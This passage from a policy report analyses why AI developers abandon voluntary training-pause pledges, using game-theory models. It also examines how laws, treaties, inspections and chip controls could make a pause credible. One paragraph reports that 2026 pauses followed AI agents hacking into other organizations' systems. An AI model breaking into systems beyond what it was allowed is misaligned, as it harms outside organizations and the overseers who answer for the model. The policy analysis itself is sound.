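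Time inconsistency and collective action problems can both contribute here, because competition increases what the developer loses by pausing and a short horizon reduces what it loses by breaking its pledge. If rivals paused too, the developer might lose only 3 by pausing, and it would keep its pledge even if it expected the race to end within two quarters.

### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

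A developer can also avoid a pause by deciding that its model has not reached the threshold. Karnofsky says that declaring that models had crossed the next thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were below the thresholds or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

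If the race in the example has no end, the developer would keep its pledge as long as everyone could see that a pause was due. But suppose outsiders have only a 30% chance of finding out that it should have declared a threshold crossed. The developer's expected loss from staying silent is then 0.3 × 18 = 5.4, less than the 10 it would lose by pausing. It would declare the crossing only if the chance of discovery exceeded about 56%.

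When the evidence is ambiguous, the developer can choose the more convenient reading each time without lying, much as governments choose convenient accounting methods under a fiscal rule. Anthropic had admitted that one of these judgements was more subjective than it would like.

Dropping the pause makes it easier for a company to be honest, since it can then report a high risk without having to stop. But the report then does less to reduce the risk. A developer could instead keep the pause and let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, preferably someone who loses nothing if training stops. Or it could use limits that depend less on judging how dangerous a model is. Athey and colleagues' work on central banks suggests this approach when outsiders cannot verify a trigger. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before a new model helps build more capable ones is a small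 step in this direction.

### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund, writing on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, see three things Anthropic could have done:

1. Keep the pledge and pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic would have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research.
2. Keep the pledge and use the exception for reckless rivals. This would have given the company a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot.
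3. Drop the pledge, explain why, and add other measures.

They prefer the third. This is reasonable if Anthropic had already decided that it would not pause. Changing the policy openly in February gave staff, customers and lawmakers time to stop relying on the promise, whereas using the exception just before a release would have given them almost none. Karnofsky also doubts that using the exception would have alarmed anyone, and thinks it might have taught other developers that they could abandon such promises whenever keeping them became inconvenient.

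But Williams and Freund's objection to using the exception also applies to version 3.0. Anthropic may still justify going ahead by pointing to its rivals' models, so it still has a reason to understate how much its own models add to the danger. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and made the exception subject to the new approval by the board and the Trust. Having to invoke an exception openly also carries a penalty, which discourages its use in ordinary times, as in Flood and Isard's model.

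The list also leaves out a smaller promise. In the example, a developer that expects the race to end in a year would break a pledge to pause if pausing reduced its payoff by 10, but keep it if the reduction were 5. Anthropic could have promised a delay of a few weeks whenever its safeguards fell short, with a longer pause only if its rivals joined. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments, such as a minimum number of staff working on safety.

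### Which explanation fits what happened later?

Anthropic was the second of the leading developers, after OpenAI, to announce a temporary pause in some of its training in 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). One would expect this if restraint is easier when a rival is also holding back. But both companies' models had just broken into other organizations' systems, so each company may simply have been reacting to its own accidents.

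The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November is harder to reconcile with the view that a lone pause never helps. According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company decided that its security and alignment (getting models to act as their developers intend) were not yet good enough for its next models. This is close to the reasoning behind the old pledge.

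Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why the company would recognize that situation and then stop.

The delay also suggests that more time can still improve security. Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. These fixes do not show that Anthropic could keep out a hostile state, but "infeasible" may be a better description of the highest level of protection than of the steps towards it.

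The collective action explanation fits much of what Anthropic said and did in 2026, but it does not explain why the company made its original pledge. In 2023 Anthropic already had rivals and expected that it could not meet some later requirements alone, yet it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse its own. Perhaps it later changed its mind about what pausing alone could achieve, which would be a case of learning. Or perhaps an unconditional promise was worth more in 2023 than a conditional one, as time inconsistency would predict.

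The direction of the changes is slightly better evidence for time inconsistency. Both major rewrites loosened the duty to pause, whereas a company that was only responding to what it learned should sometimes have tightened it. Still, two rewrites are a small sample, and Karnofsky began arguing for the second a year before it happened, so it was not a last-minute attempt to escape the pledge.

Records of what Anthropic's leaders expected in 2023 would help settle the question. If they never expected to carry out the pledge, it was not time-inconsistent, because the plan they preferred never changed. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies that year, says that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. But he did not join Anthropic full-time until 2025, so his account is weak evidence of what its leaders intended.

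### Where the comparison with central banks fails

A central bank deals with millions of workers and firms, each too small to affect the outcome, who only have to forecast what it will do. An AI developer faces a few rivals, and one might respond to a pause by pausing too while another speeds up. The leading American companies are close together and, by Amodei's estimate, rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a developer has to consider several rivals' responses at once.

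Those workers also punish a central bank by acting in their own interest. People who stop trusting an AI developer may still buy its products if its models are the best. Employees may pose a more serious threat because they can leave, but they would have to give up their jobs to do so.

A central bank sets policy every year, so people can watch it keep many small promises and respond when it breaks one. A developer may need to pause for a long time only once. People can learn something from its record of shorter delays, but a developer that accepts a delay of six weeks may not accept one of two years.

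Anyone can look up the inflation rate, even if the reasons for it aren't always clear. But the results that should trigger a pause come from tests that the developer usually designs and runs on its own unreleased models, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the developer has kept its promise.

A central bank can also recover from a mistake. If it lets inflation rise to 10%, it can bring it down again, though doing so causes a recession. A developer that wrongly goes ahead could cause an irreversible catastrophe, and the loss of trust would come too late to prevent it. One that pauses without good reason might permanently lose its place among the leaders, which is why Anthropic does not assume that pausing is the safe choice when it is in doubt.

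## Can governments and treaties make a pause credible?

A developer that writes its own pledge, tests its own models and can change the pledge by a board vote keeps most of the freedom it had before. A law or treaty could remove some of that freedom. How much depends on who decides that a pause is due, who checks compliance, what the penalty is for a breach and who can repeal the rule.

### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

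California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train very large models and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

But the developer may rewrite the framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Training a model in breach of the framework would be illegal, but the developer could avoid breaking the law by deleting the relevant sentence first. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter about changes, because the company had to publish a new version before acting on it.

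A developer can also choose which promises to make legally binding. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaching the Responsible Scaling Policy therefore does not automatically violate the Act.

The Act may do more to expose breaches than to punish them. Its largest fine equals 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the main duties cover. But the Act forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. A developer has more reason to admit that its model has crossed a threshold if a whistleblower would probably reveal it anyway.

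New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also lets developers revise their safety plans if they publish the new version. Its fines reach $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois has passed an audit law. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework, but a developer that writes its own framework can pass the audit by promising little.

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose to society. Under the Act's code of practice, they still write their own safety frameworks and may update them, but they must send the changes to the European Commission. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover and to order a model off the European market, but it cannot stop a company from training a model in California.

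### Governments postpone things too

The EU AI Act's rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. This was partly new information, since legislators had expected the standards in time. But the delay also resembles the flood plain example, because a company that expects a postponement has little reason to prepare, and when enough companies are unprepared, enforcing the deadline does so much damage that legislators postpone it. Companies that spent money to be ready on time gained little, and they may be slower to prepare for the next deadline.

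The postponed duties concern how people use AI and have little to do with training frontier models. The Omnibus also tightened the law in some ways by adding bans, including one on AI-generated intimate images. Still, a legislature postponed a deadline six days before it arrived, and a legal duty to pause would face much stronger pressure.

### Voluntary agreements with governments

The US government has preferred promises to laws. In August 2026 it offered developers a review of new models up to 30 days before their release. *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (Masnick, 2026) reports that taking part was voluntary and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. If it stays unpublished, outsiders cannot hold anyone to its terms.

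On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that even one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

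In November, six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. They agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

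| Arrangement | Who sets the requirements | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mostly the developer | Attorney general, helped by whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | The developer can rewrite its framework; legislators can repeal the Act |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Developer, supervised by the Commission | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, or loss of the EU market | EU legislators |
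| White House accord | Signatories | Outside auditor | Reputation | Any signatory, by leaving |
| Paris call | Signatories | Some independent testers | Unclear | Any signatory, by leaving |

None of the four sets a level of capability at which training must stop.

### Amodei's five rules

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a US law that would require developers to assess the risks of models they train or use internally as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to that of employees. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. InfoCom reports that the law would also make it possible to block the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed certain limits without matching progress in safeguards.

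This last power would give outsiders a decision that every version of Anthropic's policy has left to Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to still be able to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the new rules. If Congress later weakened the federal law, state laws and lawsuits would still give developers some reason to be careful.

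The waiting period is the easiest of the five rules to check, because nobody has to judge how dangerous a model is. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how it could work. The developer sends an auditor a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from the exact numbers that make up the model. The hash doesn't reveal the model, but it lets the auditor confirm later that the developer hasn't swapped in a different version. For a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later, the developer may use that version only for safety testing.

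In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with one specific incident, and a public body would then confirm or revoke the decision. The developer could not approve the exception itself, and the exception would be too narrow to use easily as a general excuse. A weakness is that the developer makes the initial decision about whether its new model is capable enough for the rule to apply. annawang suggests a penalty for getting this wrong but does not say how large.

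Anthropic's trial wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. One would expect a gap like this if a company loses less by waiting when its rivals have to wait too.

The embedded evaluators would judge whether a company's safety practices and risk controls are adequate, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them, and Anthropic has started doing so. thezvi praises the commitment but says the companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets.

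Evaluators' independence is a further difficulty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rest on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies choose. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to keep working is in much the same position as a central bank governor whom the finance minister can dismiss.

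### OpenAI's common limits

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone", according to Business Standard. The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

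A limit on perplexity, like a deficit limit, leaves less room for convenient judgements than a rule against "dangerous" models, because anyone with the model and an agreed test text can compute perplexity. But developers could get around it, much as governments use creative accounting to get around deficit limits. A developer could train a model to use tools or carry out long tasks, making it more dangerous without making it much better at predicting text. Pachocki would therefore use other measurements too. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should start.

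Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, followed on 30 November with a post arguing for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They say shared standards would keep careful developers from falling behind, but interpreting those standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

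The two executives said they wanted common rules because OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals hold themselves to similar standards, and because its pause in September had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A common limit would reduce that disadvantage if each company believed the others would respect it. OpenAI will help a little by publishing its progress on perplexity, although the figures are commercially sensitive. The proposal does not yet name anyone who could punish a company for crossing the limit or leaving the agreement.

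### Who would control the regulator?

Critics often object that such rules protect the companies that already lead. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. This answers the objection well for start-ups that stay small or build on other companies' models, but less well for one that wants to challenge the leaders, because the rules would start to apply just as it caught up.

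Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November proposal. He added that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). This second point is harder to answer, because a new AI regulator would probably not share the Fed's protection from presidents who want to fire its leaders. A president could then press it to approve a favoured company's model or block a critic's. McCallum's objection to central bank contracts applies here too, because the power to enforce the promise has only moved to the government.

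Other critics think the proposal is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A permanent ban would remove the argument about when safeguards are good enough, though someone would still have to define superintelligence. Future Congresses would also have to give up more to keep the ban as the technology became more useful.

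All of these bills face a president who opposes broad restrictions. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but could advance once Democrats control both houses of Congress in January.

### When one country slows down alone

A US law would not bind developers in China. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In its scenario, an unrestrained race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the leader alone makes its researchers use only models that are several months old, a rule much like Amodei's waiting period, the leader's own models become less dangerous. But the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world rises to 87%, because the rule slows the leader most at the end, when models are most powerful, and lets the follower draw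 close.

This result depends on Gan's assumptions, including that the danger ends once either country completes the transition to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. It still gives a reason to combine a waiting period with measures that slow the follower. In the model, if the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, or about 15 months if half as much of the leader's knowledge leaked abroad. Amodei's proposals include tighter security for models and research secrets, as well as a block on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

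### When is it credible to restart?

The two countries could instead agree to pause together while continuing their safety research. Gan gives each country the following payoffs, all chosen for illustration:

| What happens | Payoff to each country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| One advances secretly and the other keeps waiting | 3.2 for the one that advances, 0.6 for the other |

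Without inspections, each country does better by advancing its AI programme regardless of what the other does, so both race. Inspections help only if a country that catches its rival cheating would restart its own programme. Restarting wins back half of the strategic control over the outcome. Gan sets the value of full control at 4 and the chance of surviving a race at 60%, so this half is worth 0.6 × ½ × 4 = 1.2. Restarting also adds 0.6 to development costs and raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 40%. The added risk is a further loss of 0.2, because the country values survival at 1 even without control. The gain of 1.2 exceeds the total loss of 0.8, so the threat to restart is credible.

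If racing were more dangerous, the threat to restart the race could stop being credible. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, a country that caught its rival cheating would prefer to keep waiting if a race carried more than about a 53% chance of catastrophe. The rival would know this and cheat, just as a central bank had no reason to keep its word when it could count on immediate forgiveness.

When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% risk, no amount of inspection can deter cheating at the start of the pause. The threat to respond by racing becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

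### Why the agreement needs review dates

Going back to the original payoffs, a cheat who escapes detection gets 3.2 and one whom inspectors catch in time gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of being caught in time is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%

"In time" means before the follower overtakes the paused leader. Even while both sides obey the pause, the time a follower would need to overtake by cheating shrinks, because each country keeps adding chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up faster. Inspectors then have to work harder to keep the chance of detection at 32%.

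| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection, per country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so after almost 19 months neither would pay for the inspections that keep the other from cheating. Nothing visible has changed by then, and the leader's models are exactly as far ahead as they were on the first day.

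A treaty that fixes its inspection standard at the start will become too weak. Detecting a breach within ten months would be soon enough on the first day but too late a year into the pause. Review dates let the parties tighten the standard or agree on an earlier end. Halving the cost of inspection would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, and a verified promise by both countries to do equal safety research would extend it to about 25 months. If the leader needed two months to restart, the agreement would last only 11 months.

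The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year US-Chinese pause. Gan's model mainly shows what such a plan would have to overcome, and its dates are not forecasts. The problem is worse if the two countries have similar computing power. A follower with as much as the leader could erase a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and with Gan's inspection costs no agreement could begin.

The model also leaves out some drawbacks of inspection, such as the risk that inspectors learn military secrets. It counts being overtaken during the pause as a serious defeat, although in Gan's own scenario the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

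Gan studies secret cheating, but a country might also withdraw openly. It would gain less than by cheating secretly, because the other country could restart at once and both would be back in a race worth 1.0. Neither country would want to withdraw while the agreement is worth more than that. But after month 19 both would be willing to leave, and a clause forbidding withdrawal would not change their reasons.

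### Signals and foreclosed options

Treaties usually leave a country able to break its promise but are meant to make doing so unattractive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls such measures *costly signals* and distinguishes them from *foreclosure guarantees*, which make breaking the promise difficult or impossible. The paper examines how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It does not cover promises not to build such AI, so applying the distinction to a pause is this report's own extension.

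A president who publicly promises to pause sends a costly signal, because breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. Patell and Guest see two problems with such signals. Powerful AI may be worth so much that a penalty that looks large today will seem trivial once the AI is within reach. The next government may also have different aims, so a rival can infer little from even a sincere promise about what will happen in five years. They also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit.

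A pause could face both problems. The temptation to break it grows as the technology gets closer, and it would probably have to outlast several elections. Removing an option is more reassuring than promising not to use it, because the reassurance doesn't depend on what a later government wants. The removal need not be permanent, since, as Patell and Guest note, a rival may only need reassurance until the strategic situation changes.

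### Stopping the chips

Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, propose a pause that comes close to removing the option of breaking it. Countries would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and gradually retire the training chips they already have. Factories could still make chips that run approved models, including some with a single model built permanently into the circuits. People could keep using AI, and the professors think such a pause could last a decade or more.

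They argue that the chip supply chain makes a pause enforceable. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. Training a model well beyond today's best would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone cheating would have to hide the chips or convince everyone that they were being used for something else.

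This plan would also slow the process Gan describes, in which an agreement to stop training gets harder to keep as the parties accumulate chips that could train models. If they stopped making those chips and retired the old ones, a cheat would need more time to catch up, so the same inspections would be more effective. Better training methods would have the opposite effect, because a cheat would have to hide fewer chips.

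A country that withdrew from the pause after the old chips were gone could not resume training at once. It would first have to make new chips in large numbers, which would give other countries time to notice and respond. If its factories needed new machines, the Dutch government could refuse to let ASML export them.

The professors admit several difficulties. Inspectors would have to watch chip factories closely, and the companies whose models had already won approval could become monopolists, a stronger form of Le Pogam's complaint. Leaders in Washington and Beijing may also lack the patience to cooperate for so long. The beginning would be the most dangerous period, because both countries would still have large stocks of training chips, nobody would have a complete count of them, and a government that withdrew could resume training the next day.
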